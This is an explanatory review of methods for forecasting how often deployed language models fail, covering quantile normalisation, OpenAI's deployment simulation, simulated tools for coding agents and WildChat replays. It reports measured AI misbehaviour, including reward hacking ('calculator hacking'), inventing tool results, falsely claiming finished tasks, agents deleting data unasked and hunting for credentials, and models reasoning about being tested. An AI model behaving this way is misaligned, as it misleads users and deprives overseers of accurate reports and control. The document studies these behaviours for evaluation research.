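Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, tested this with four judge models on five sets of replies that people had also marked from 1 to 5. They used some of the human marks to estimate the correction g(j) = F_human⁻¹(F_judge(j)), where j is the judge's mark, and then applied it to held-out replies.

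The median error fell by 31% to 0.53 points, so it was originally about 0.77. The distance between the two distributions fell by 28%, and the share of marks that exactly matched the human mark rose from about 42% to 55%. The paper's table and conclusion are inconsistent about how many methods the researchers compared and where some ranked, so these improvements are more reliable than the claim that quantile matching came first overall.

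The correction didn't change how the judges ranked the replies, because an increasing function preserves order. The rank correlation between the judges' marks and the human marks was 0.494 both before and after. Nearly half of the corrected marks were still wrong. Another method, which gives more weight to similar marked examples, had a slightly smaller error on individual replies (0.52) but matched the overall distribution less well.

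The correction also worked badly for every judge on one of the five sets, BiGGen Bench, where each question has its own marking instructions. Subasic and colleagues tried many other corrections on that set, and none worked well. A single function can correct a judge that always scores half a point too high, but not one that scores too high on some questions and too low on others.

*ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar correction to compare the personality traits of language models with those of people. It replaces each of the judge's scores with an average of human scores at about the same percentile. The human reference group has only 47 or 94 people, depending on the trait. With 47 people, a single participant determines the top 2% of the scale. All the paper's main results include the correction, so they don't show how much difference it made.

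Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026) used quantile normalisation less successfully in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*. They had six language models judge the same software tasks in eight languages, and ranked the models by how highly they scored the work. On a scale from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reverse order), the average agreement between rankings in different languages was 0.650 with the raw scores and −0.097 after quantile normalisation.

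This probably happened because the researchers gave every judge the same distribution of scores. If each judge has the same average over the eight languages, a judge that scores higher than the others in English must score lower in some other language, so no consistent ranking can remain. Mahmood and colleagues included quantile normalisation as a control and didn't expect it to do well. Their own method estimates how far each judge departs from its usual level in a particular language and subtracts only that, which raised the agreement to 0.902. Agreement between languages doesn't make a ranking correct, but the fall to about zero shows that quantile normalisation can erase a consistent difference between judges.

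If an evaluator compared two AI models by normalising each one's harmfulness scores to the same traffic sample, both models would get the same average score, even if one was far more harmful.

### Right on average, wrong on single examples

The most direct evidence on single examples comes from research on how language models work internally. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, replaced part of one layer in a small language model with 32,768 artificial neurons, only 32 of which are active on any token (a word or part of a word). They had a second language model describe in a sentence what each neuron responds to. A third, Llama 3, then read each description with a passage of text and predicted how active the neuron would be.

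Llama 3 predicted far too much activity. It identified only about 80% of inactive neurons as inactive, so it would have wrongly activated some 6,500 neurons on every token. Paulo and Belrose therefore applied quantile normalisation to each neuron's predictions to give them the same distribution as its true activations.

The normalised predictions had the right frequencies, but they were often wrong about when a neuron was active. Normalisation set many false activations to zero, along with many correct ones. With all its neurons replaced by these predictions, the language model predicted text about as well as an earlier version that had seen only 10–15% of the training data. Assuming that no neuron was ever active gave only slightly worse results. Predictions without normalisation gave much worse results still, similar to those of a model with hardly any training.

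An average neuron in this experiment is active on about one token in 1,000, so predicting its activity is like searching for rare inputs. Normalisation can ensure that only one prediction in 1,000 is above zero, but it keeps the highest predictions, whether or not the neuron is active on those tokens.

Paulo and Belrose also note that, even in a small sample, the observed share of values at or below a given level is right on average. The estimated inverse distribution function, which gives the percentiles, is not. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on one token in 1,000 and zero on the rest. Its true 99.95th percentile is 5. In a sample of 100 tokens, the estimate of that percentile is the highest value, which will be zero about 90% of the time. The average estimate is therefore about 0.5, a tenth of the true value.

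Paulo and Belrose had 10 million tokens for the true activations but only 10,000 predictions for each neuron, because predictions take a lot of compute. They suspect that random variation in those predictions mattered more than the bias. With only 1,000 predictions, the results got much worse. When they took the reference distribution from the same passages they were predicting, the results improved enough to beat predicting that no neuron is ever active. But this requires knowing the true activations on those passages, which would defeat the purpose in most applications.

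### Matching features separately or together

Matching one feature at a time reproduces each feature's marginal distribution but not the joint distribution, which describes the combinations in which features occur. Suppose a traffic sample has two messages, a harmless one of 10 words and a risky one of 200 words. An evaluation set has a harmless prompt of 90 words and a risky one of 15 words. After the evaluator normalises risk and length separately, the harmless prompt has a length of 200 and the risky prompt has a length of 10. The risk values and the lengths each match the traffic perfectly, but neither combination occurs there.

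Some methods match many features together. *Matching High-Dimensional Geometric Quantiles for Test-Time Adaptation of Transformers and Convolutional Networks* (Danda, Challa and colleagues, 2026) does this for image classifiers that have to work on distorted photographs. The method trains an extra network to modify each photograph before it reaches the classifier, so that the classifier's internal features have the same joint distribution as they do for clean photographs. Unlike ordinary quantile normalisation, this changes the input itself. Matching makes sense here because the distorted photographs differ from the clean ones by the distortion and not by what they show.

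Even a perfect match of the features can give the wrong answers. Danda and colleagues illustrate this with two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. Rotating the picture 180 degrees puts each crescent exactly where the other was. The overall cloud of points is unchanged, so the features match perfectly, but every point now has the wrong class.

To avoid matching the classes the wrong way round, Danda and colleagues begin training with a network that leaves the photographs unchanged. The classifier already does better than chance on distorted photographs, so the correct match should be closer to this starting point than a match with the classes swapped. They prove that this works under certain conditions. In their plots of moderately to severely distorted photographs, the corrected features still separate the classes after the uncorrected features have stopped doing so.

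Similarly, two sets of prompts could match on risk, length, subject and every other measured feature, and the model could still fail on different kinds of prompts in each set.

### No test on deployment traffic

No published study seems to have normalised a language model's evaluation scores to deployment traffic in this way and then checked whether the results predicted its behaviour after release. The claim that quantile normalisation improves transfer is therefore untested. A developer could test it by forecasting a failure rate before release, once with normalised scores and once without, and comparing both forecasts with the rate measured afterwards. Showing that the normalised scores resemble the traffic wouldn't be enough, because the procedure guarantees this.

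## Replaying real conversations through a new model

Replaying takes its inputs directly from deployment traffic, whereas reweighting and quantile normalisation start from prompts that someone chose and then try to correct for the choice. Each input is a prefix, a recorded conversation up to and including one of the user's messages, and the unreleased model writes the next reply. If the evaluator picks prefixes at random, the mix of inputs matches deployment traffic without any weights, at least for the period the recordings cover.

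OpenAI calls its version of this method deployment simulation. Three of its researchers described a forerunner, called production evaluations, in a December 2025 blog post. The full method appeared in June 2026 in the paper by Williams and colleagues and in OpenAI's shorter post, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

### How deployment simulation works

The procedure has five steps:

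1. Pick user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model reply to each prefix, using software that resembles the live product as closely as possible.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of failure that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for the graders (the models that label whether a reply shows a given failure), and count the failures.
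5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the two sets of rates.

The forecast for each kind of failure is a simple proportion:

forecast rate = replayed replies that show the failure / all replayed replies

Each prefix appears in the sample about as often as it does in traffic, so this proportion directly estimates the sum Σ p(x) × f(x). One reply per prefix is enough for this estimate, even though a single reply is little evidence of how the model usually responds to that prefix.

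The fifth step is unusual for a safety evaluation because it involves a forecast that can turn out to be wrong, such as 25 hateful replies per 100,000. A score of 0.9 on a set of hard prompts can't be checked in this way because it doesn't predict anything that anyone could count.

Replay only approximates a real conversation with the new model. Each prefix contains the old model's replies, so the new model has to continue a conversation that might have gone differently if it had written those replies itself. The replay also stops after one reply, so the user never reacts to what the new model wrote. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

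The final check is also limited because it uses the same graders as the forecast. If a grader flags too many replies, it will probably do so both before and after release, so the two rates can agree while both are too high. An accurate forecast therefore predicts the rate at which the grader will flag replies, which may differ from the real failure rate.

### The test on four GPT-5 models

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from between August 2025 and March 2026. They looked only at the "Thinking" versions, which reason at length before they reply. For GPT-5.4 they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were forms of disallowed content, such as harassment or encouraging a user to depend on the chatbot. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a search. The forecasts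 for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

They compared the simulation with two simpler ways of forecasting. One was to assume that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2. The other used the hard prompts from OpenAI's system cards. For each category, they fitted a straight line relating the logarithm of past models' failure rates on the hard prompts to the logarithm of their failure rates in deployment, then used it to forecast GPT-5.4's failure rate in deployment. The hard prompts cover only nine of the 20 categories.

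### Predicting which way a rate will move

A developer deciding whether to release a model may mainly want to know whether a failure will become more or less common. Nine categories and three changes of model gave 27 cases in which both the simulation and the hard prompts could predict the direction.

| Size of the real change | Cases | Simulation right | Hard prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
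| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

For large changes, the simulation did much better. Its only mistake was on sexual content, where it predicted a fall from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 but the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies. For small changes, neither method did much better than chance. This matters less, since a small change is unlikely to affect the decision to release a model.

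The simulation's lead over the hard prompts on large changes comes from five cases, three of which concern extremism. None of the models failed on any of the hard prompts about extremism, so those prompts predicted no change each time, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. Without those three cases, the simulation would score nine out of ten and the hard prompts seven out of ten. The lack of failures is a real weakness in the test, but it is limited to one small set of prompts.

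Some of the simulation's successes also rest on very few replies. It correctly predicted that extremism would become more common with GPT-5.4, based on a rise from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000. In a sample of 200,000 conversations, about the number the researchers had from GPT-5.2's deployment, that is a difference of about one reply.

The 12 out of 13 result is also hard to use in practice, because nobody knows before release which changes will turn out to be large. A developer therefore can't tell which new forecasts belong to the group where the simulation is nearly always right.

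### Predicting the rates themselves

Across all 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three models), the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5, so for a failure that occurs 10 times per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000.

These figures mostly reflect that some failures are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the realised rates range from about 2 to 322 per 100,000, so any method that roughly identifies the common failures will have a high correlation. On the published GPT-5.4 figures, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates, and the median error is about 1.5 for both.

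The table shows some of the forecasts, per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, realised | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

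The method's best result is in the first row: misreported tool results became about three times as common, almost exactly as the simulation forecast. For fabricated facts, where the model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise, assuming no change would have been much more accurate than the simulation's forecast.

Williams and colleagues had written down in advance how they would judge the forecasts. For a forecast p, and K failures among N real replies, the score is

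−[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better because it means the observed count was less surprising given the forecast. The simulation scored better than the assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. In a significance test that treated the sign of each category's difference as random, an average at least as favourable to the simulation occurred about 66% of the time (p = 0.66), so the test does not support the claim that the simulation beats assuming no change.

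This score puts the most weight on common failures, so a few categories decided the outcome. The simulation's forecast was off by a factor of 2.5 for fabricated facts and 21 for calculator hacking, yet the error on fabricated facts hurt its average more, and its success on tool results almost cancelled that error. When Williams and colleagues compared multiplicative errors instead, the simulation was closer than an assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, and in three of the nine that changed less. This is roughly as expected, since that assumption is hard to beat when little changes. But the researchers also think their replay software biased the rates, and a constant bias does the most harm where the true rate hardly moves.

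### The preregistered comparisons

The simulation beat the forecasts based on hard prompts, scoring better in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). This result is weaker than it looks because Williams and colleagues changed the analysis twice after first registering it.

The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they made the replay software more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. They report that none of them looked at the real rates until the next day. After looking, they found two mistakes in the figures for the simpler methods, both of which had made the simulation look better by comparison. One was an error in the code for the hard-prompt forecasts. The other was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

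| Version of the analysis | p, against no change | p, against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, with improved replay software | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with both mistakes corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The researchers deserve credit for correcting mistakes that had helped their own method and publishing all three versions. But the final comparison used figures they had changed after seeing the outcomes, and they say it should not count as confirmatory. The forecasts they registered before release did not significantly beat either of the simpler methods.

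The hard prompts were also at a disadvantage because the researchers had only three earlier models to fit each line to, and a line through three points can be badly wrong. GPT-5.4 did not fail on any of the hard prompts about non-violent crime, so the fitted line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4. That category accounts for more than a third of the simulation's total lead. A developer with data from more past models might get better forecasts from the same prompts.

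### Calculator hacking

The clearest success and the worst failure of deployment simulation both involve calculator hacking, in which a model does arithmetic with its browser tool while appearing to search. This behavior first appeared with GPT-5.1. OpenAI classifies it as reward hacking, which means earning a good score in training in a way the developers didn't intend.

Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from GPT-5's deployment through GPT-5.1, and their automated audit identified calculator hacking as a new kind of failure. The audit could find this even if the old conversations contained no calculator hacking, because GPT-5.1 produced the behaviour in response to ordinary questions.

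Calculator hacking is only one example, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit. It was also fairly common, which made it easier to find. Williams and colleagues describe the result as limited evidence that the audit is sensitive enough. They found no new kind of failure in GPT-5.4's real traffic, so that release was no test of whether the audit would have caught one.

The simulation was much worse at forecasting the rate. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so a developer reading the forecast would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved, when it was about to become three times as common. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

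### Where the errors came from

To separate the error due to changed conversations from the error due to the replay software, Williams and colleagues ran a second replay of GPT-5.4, this time on prefixes from its own deployment. They could then compare three rates for each failure:

- the rate when GPT-5.4 replies to GPT-5.2's conversations, which is the forecast
- the rate when GPT-5.4 replies to GPT-5.4's conversations in the replay software
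- the real rate in GPT-5.4's deployment

The forecast and the second replay use the same model and the same software, so a difference between them comes from the conversations. The second replay and the real deployment use the same model and the same kind of conversations, so a difference there comes from the software. The two ratios multiply to give the whole error:

forecast / real rate = (forecast / second replay) × (second replay / real rate)

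Suppose the real rate is 40 per 100,000, the second replay gives 10 and the forecast is 8. The software lowers the rate by a factor of 4 and the old conversations lower it by a further factor of 1.25, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 5. The two errors can also cancel. If the forecast had been 40, it would have matched the real rate even though the software's error was still a factor of 4.

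Williams and colleagues suspect that the largest errors, apparently including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from running the replays on different software from the live product, a difference they say they have since fixed. With a perfect replay environment, the worst error would have been only a factor of about 2.5. Tools also cause errors, because a web search in a replay may not return what it would have returned to the user.

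This is strong evidence that matching the inputs is not enough. The second replay used inputs from the deployment the researchers were trying to predict, which is about as close a match as possible, and some of the rates were still badly wrong.

The inputs can still matter, though. A factor of 2.5 is already larger than many of the changes a developer would want to detect. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were also similar products, released three months apart, and people presumably used them in much the same way. A launch with a major new tool could change the conversations far more. The measurement of the input error also has a weakness, because both rates in that comparison come from the replay software. If the software suppresses a failure almost completely, both rates will be close to zero, and the comparison will reveal little about how the change in conversations affects the failure in real use.

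Replaying only the latest conversations may reduce the input error. Within a single deployment, rates often varied more from week to week than between one model and the next. But OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so changes in traffic may not fully explain the variation.

### Simulating tools for coding agents

The replay environment is hardest to get right for agents, models that use tools to carry out long tasks. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls to read files, run programs and contact other services. By the time of the replay, the files have changed and the services may return something else. Connecting an unreleased model to the real systems would also be dangerous, because the model might delete data or leak a password during the test.

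Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the agent's tools. When the agent issues a command, the simulator writes a plausible result. They tested this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex, the company's coding agent. The original agent was GPT-5.4, and the replays used GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had not yet released.

To measure realism, they showed a third model (the discriminator) the start of a task with two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the simulated one half of the time. At first it did so only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator four aids:

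- the record of the original task, so that it could return the same result when the new agent issued the same command
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run many commands for real
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

With all four aids, the discriminator picked the simulated run 49.5% of the time. Each tested aid appeared to help on its own, and the benefits added up.

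A near-perfect score on this test doesn't guarantee accurate failure rates. The discriminator judged whole tasks, most of which contain no serious failure, so the simulation could be convincing in general but wrong in the few situations that lead an agent to do something harmful. The record of the original task is least useful when the new model takes a different approach from the old one. The simulator and the discriminator were both based on GPT-5.4, so they may have had some of the same weaknesses.

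A more direct check is to simulate a model whose real failure rates are known. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks, the simulated rates were close to the real ones, with differences OpenAI describes as "just about, within error bars". This is encouraging, but it tests only the environment. GPT-5.4 is also the easiest model to simulate, because it would tend to issue the same commands as in the original record.

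### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI still publishes forecasts in its system cards, the documents that accompany each new model. So far it doesn't appear to have compared any of the later ChatGPT forecasts with what happened after release.

In the April 2026 card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI called the method "still experimental" and warned of sometimes significant biases. Before a replay, software removes personal details from the conversations, so they differ slightly from the ones users had. OpenAI suspected that this removal was causing the grader to report fabricated facts where there were none.

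By the time OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card in July, the replay software had changed so much that the company considered it infeasible to check the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly. It said it would make such checks a priority in future. The card does report how well the new software reproduced GPT-5.5's real rates from GPT-5.5's own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for dishonesty and similar failures. Sampling noise could explain most of the disallowed-content errors, but not several of the others.

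OpenAI also began simulating both the old model and the new one, GPT-5.6 Sol, instead of comparing a simulated rate for the new model with a real rate for the old one. If the software halves every rate, the ratio between the two models is still correct. This works only if the software affects both models equally, which is least certain for failures that depend on tools. In the card, OpenAI forecasts about 30% fewer false claims to have finished a task and no calculator hacking, among other changes. The second forecast is less reassuring because the earlier software missed most of the calculator hacking in GPT-5.4.

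The closest thing to a confirmation comes from coding. In a simulation of work inside OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol more often than GPT-5.5 took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. OpenAI reports that it saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use of the model, but the card gives no figures for that comparison. Some of the replayed tasks also came from employees' use of a nearly finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast did not rely only on an older model's traffic.

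OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks through GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring software flagged 34 of Astra's runs for seriously unwanted actions and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a 53% reduction. Because the counts are small, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Excluding tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test made little difference. Searches for passwords and other credentials became more common, even though flags fell overall. A similar comparison on 50,319 tasks found 42 flags for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, and 66 for the comparison model.

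The simulated runs were somewhat less convincing than in the original research. The discriminator mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time, but OpenAI was using a newer discriminator model by then, so the figures aren't directly comparable. OpenAI treats these results as a signal about risk inside the company, where people use the models differently from the public. It doesn't appear to have published a forecast of Astra's behaviour in ChatGPT, or a comparison of the GPT-5.6 Sol forecasts with that model's real rates. GPT-5.4 still seems to be the only model for which OpenAI has published both ChatGPT forecasts fixed before it looked at the outcomes and the outcomes themselves.

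## What an imperfect match costs

OpenAI forecast GPT-5.4's failure rates from conversations that were only a few months old. Most evaluators don't have inputs that close to current traffic. Outside researchers can't see private conversations, and a developer's own recordings become a worse match when the developer adds a tool or changes the product. How much older or different inputs hurt a forecast depends on how far they have drifted from current traffic and on which failures the evaluator wants to predict.

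### Replaying old public conversations

Williams and colleagues tested this with WildChat, a set of a million conversations collected between April 2023 and May 2024 from people who agreed to have their chats published in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations, picked at random, through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and compared the failure rates with the real rates in ChatGPT.

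Replays of conversations that were two or three years old, from a different group of users, had a mean multiplicative error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent private traffic. The average error was only about 40% larger. But some of the error in both figures comes from the replay software and would remain even with perfect inputs.

The experiment also doesn't show how quickly a developer's own traffic goes out of date, because WildChat differs from ChatGPT traffic in more than age. People who let strangers read their chats may avoid sensitive subjects. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. To isolate the effect of age, someone would have to replay conversations of different ages from the same product. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published such a comparison.

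Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would show less of a given failure, and they were right 63.9% of the time. This is better than chance (p = 0.0025), but a developer who relied on these predictions would be wrong about one time in three. Predictions made by replaying private traffic were right in 20 of 27 cases (74%), though on a different set of comparisons.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report the same kind of experiment with two more models, GPT-5 and the older o3, in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a companion post on OpenAI's research blog. Their numbers differ from the paper's because of the added models. Across 19 kinds of failure, the correlation between the WildChat rates and the real rates was 0.65, compared with 0.91 for replayed private traffic in the paper. About 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of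 11 of the real rate, so some errors were much larger than the average factor of two or three.

Some of these errors are unavoidable in a sample of this size. GPT-5.2's real rate for extremism was 0.8 per 100,000 replies, so even a perfect replay of 100,000 conversations would produce about one case on average, and could easily produce none or three. A failure needs a real rate of about 3 per 100,000 to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

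Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the five models within each category, once by their WildChat rates and once by their real rates. The rank correlation averaged 0.57 over 18 categories (p = 0.00002). This is better evidence than the overall correlation that WildChat rates reflect differences between models, because a category that is common for every model can't raise it. Still, a correlation of 0.57 makes the WildChat ranking useful but far from reliable. With five models, swapping the best and the third best gives a correlation of 0.6 and leaves only seven of the ten pairs in the right order.

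WildChat also elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in its deployment.

Developers usually hide a model's raw reasoning, so outside researchers also have a harder time grading whether the model was being dishonest. Without the reasoning, the mean forecast error on the misalignment categories (mostly forms of dishonesty) rose from 2.5 to 3.1 in the paper and from 3.6 to 4.0 in the post. The increase in the paper wasn't statistically significant. The error increased most for concealed uncertainty, where it about tripled.

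The gap between 2.5 and 3.6 is more surprising. If both averages cover the same categories and count every model equally, the errors for o3 and GPT-5 must have averaged about 5. These are the two oldest models in the experiment, so their users were the closest in time to WildChat's. The age of the conversations therefore can't fully explain the errors.

### Failures tied to tool use

WildChat should be least useful for failures that arise when a model uses tools or carries out long tasks, because its conversations contain little of either. Sheahan and Carroll mark six of their categories as most relevant to such work:

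- claiming to have finished a task without doing so
- promising to work in the background
- presenting fabricated facts
- lying about tools
- calculator hacking
- concealing uncertainty

They report that multiplicative errors in these six categories were "about 37× larger" than in the rest. This can't be a ratio of ordinary averages. The post gives a mean error of 3.6 for eight misalignment categories, including these six, so the eight errors add up to 28.8. A multiplicative error can't be below 1, so the other two categories account for at least 2 of that total, and the six can average at most 26.8 / 6, or about 4.5. The errors in all the remaining categories are also at least 1, so the ratio can't exceed about 4.5.

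The paper's results suggest the same. Its mean error for misalignment categories is only 2.5, and most categories overall had average errors within a factor of three. The post may have meant "37% larger", which would fit these figures, but nothing in it confirms this.

Sheahan and Carroll also found that the six categories had significantly higher regret, which is how much worse a forecast scores than the true rate would have scored. They used the same likelihood-based score as in the GPT-5.4 test. For a rare failure with real rate r and forecast p, the regret per reply is approximately

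r × [ln(r / p) − 1 + p / r]

The part in brackets depends only on the ratio of the two rates. When the forecast is half the real rate, that part is always about 0.19, so the regret is 0.19 × r. Common failures therefore have more regret than rare ones when their forecasts are off by the same factor. In GPT-5.4's traffic, the six categories had an average rate of about 180 per 100,000, compared with fewer than 30 for the others, so forecasts off by the same factor would give the six about six times as much regret.

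WildChat may still predict these failures less accurately, but we can't tell by how much from the published figures. The evidence on agents is also indirect, because the real rates came from ChatGPT, where long tasks with tools are much less common than in OpenAI's coding product. Williams and colleagues say that using public data to predict agents' behaviour would need its own validation.

### Measuring how far prompts have moved

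If evaluators could use the distance between two sets of prompts to predict how much a model's performance would differ between them, they would not need to wait for real failure rates. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) looked for such a relationship within WildChat, using a method they call LENS (LLM Evaluation under Natural prompt Shift).

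They took the first message from 479,000 English conversations and divided the messages in three ways: into 12 periods of time, into eight groups of users (by how early they joined and how much they wrote), and into nine places, such as California, Paris and Tokyo. Pairing these up gave 192 settings, each with one set of prompts for training a model and a different set for testing it. They measured the distance between the two sets in four ways:

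- **MAUVE** represents each prompt as a list of numbers, sorts similar prompts into clusters, and compares how often each set falls into each cluster. A score near 1 means the sets are alike, and a score near 0 means they hardly overlap.
- **The Δ-score** is the chance that a random test prompt is at least as typical of the training set as a random training prompt is. It is 0.5 if nothing has shifted.
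- **Perplexity** is higher when the test prompts are less predictable to a model trained on the training set.
- **BLEU** counts the short runs of words that the two sets share.

To measure the loss from an imperfect match, Seegmiller and Preum further trained three small open models on the first set of prompts, using replies from OpenAI's models as examples. They trained a second copy of each model, the "oracle", on prompts from the same source as the test. Both copies then answered 100 test prompts in each setting, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, picked the better answer or declared a tie.

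| Prompts differ by | MAUVE | Δ-score | BLEU | Mismatched model loses | Wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Random split, for comparison | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 | – | – | – |

Perplexity was less informative and often close to its value for a random split, perhaps because the models had already been trained on so much text.

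The prompts moved further apart over time, and the mismatched model lost more often as they did. For example, a model trained on the first four periods lost 53% of comparisons on prompts from four periods later and won 30%. The prompts seem to have become longer and more demanding. A typical early one asked for sentences using the word "impartial", while a later one gave detailed instructions for writing image descriptions in a set format.

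But the distance is a poor guide to how much a mismatch matters when the reason for the shift changes. By MAUVE, user groups differ less than time periods do, yet the mismatched model loses about twice as often across user groups. California and Tokyo have a MAUVE of 0.54, the same as the average for time periods, but the loss rate between them is 77%, compared with 44% for time periods.

The design probably explains some of this. In the time settings, the oracle trained on every period up to the test period, so much of its training data came from the same periods as the mismatched model's. In the other settings, the two copies trained on separate groups.

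The results for groups and places are also suspiciously one-sided. Excluding ties, the oracle won at least about 98% of the comparisons, although both copies came from the same base model and were only lightly trained. Seegmiller and Preum removed repeated prompts and kept the oracle's training prompts separate from the test prompts. But heavy users often sent many versions of one template, so near-copies could remain in both sets, and the oracle may have been trained on almost the same prompts it was tested on. A few heavy users could similarly affect the results for a whole place. For instance, two of the sample prompts from Pennsylvania are nearly identical requests for scripts about college sports.

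The study doesn't give loss rates for the random splits. That control would help to settle this by showing how often one copy beats the other when the prompts haven't shifted at all. The study also covers only first messages, and it starts from a version of WildChat without toxic conversations, which a safety evaluator would most want to keep.

LENS measures how much training on the wrong prompts hurts a model, whereas distribution matching concerns the prompts used to test it. If a chatbot handles last year's prompts and this year's equally well, an old evaluation set will still give the right answer. LENS does provide evidence that real prompts change considerably within about a year, and that a single measure of distance between texts can't replace measuring failures.

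### Why ordinary chats rank models like a high-stakes audit

A poorly matched test can get the rates wrong and still rank the models correctly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives an example involving metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it is being tested or overseen. Models that metagamed often respected warnings more in real use than in comparable test cases, so the test made them look worse than they were. Even so, models with better test scores tended to do better in real use.

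Sheahan and Carroll found a much more striking agreement. They had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, then had GPT-5.4 flag any reply it judged misaligned, without giving it a list of failures to look for. They compared the resulting ranking of the models with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations about high-stakes matters such as deception, self-preservation and undermining human oversight.

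Eleven models appeared in both sets of results, and the rank correlation was 0.973. Of the 55 pairs of models, 53 were in the same order in both rankings. Moving one model two places would make the rankings identical.

This is puzzling because the inputs have so little in common. WildChat prompts are mostly short, ordinary and out of date, and nobody wrote them to provoke disastrous failures. A failure that occurs less than about once in 3,300 replies will often not appear in a sample of 10,000, so the WildChat ranking must depend mainly on fairly common failures.

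One of Sheahan and Carroll's two explanations is that models have a general safety trait, so a model that behaves badly in small ways is also more likely to behave badly when the stakes are high. If so, a test that is easy to run on ordinary chats could give early warning of problems that are hard to observe directly.

The other explanation, which Sheahan and Carroll call more cautious, is that common failures largely determine Petri's overall score too. A model can lose marks in a high-stakes scenario for ordinary reasons, such as making something up, agreeing too readily to a request or following instructions badly. Both tests would then be measuring general quality, and their agreement would be weak evidence about rare, serious misconduct. They don't know which explanation is right.

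Some of the agreement could also come from models improving over time, since both sets of results show a similar trend across model releases. If newer models are better at nearly everything, any two reasonable tests will rank old and new models in roughly the same order. This may also be why the agreement is so much closer than the 63.9% accuracy on individual failures, which came from comparing three successive models from one company.

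Bias in the grader is a less likely cause. An OpenAI model graded the WildChat replies and might have favoured other OpenAI models, but a strong bias should have made the ranking less like Petri's. Using o3 as the grader changed the order of only five of the 105 pairs among all 15 models, although o3 is also an OpenAI model. The match with Petri is itself slightly uncertain, because Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some model names in the published chart from the models' release dates.

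Researchers could separate the explanations most directly by splitting Petri's score, ranking the models once on serious failures, such as sabotaging oversight, and once on ordinary ones. If common failures explain the agreement, the WildChat ranking should match the ranking on ordinary failures well and the ranking on serious failures much less well. If a general trait explains it, the WildChat ranking should match both well. Serious failures may be so few that the ranking based on them is mostly noise, so researchers would also need to check that the models rank similarly on two halves of the serious scenarios.

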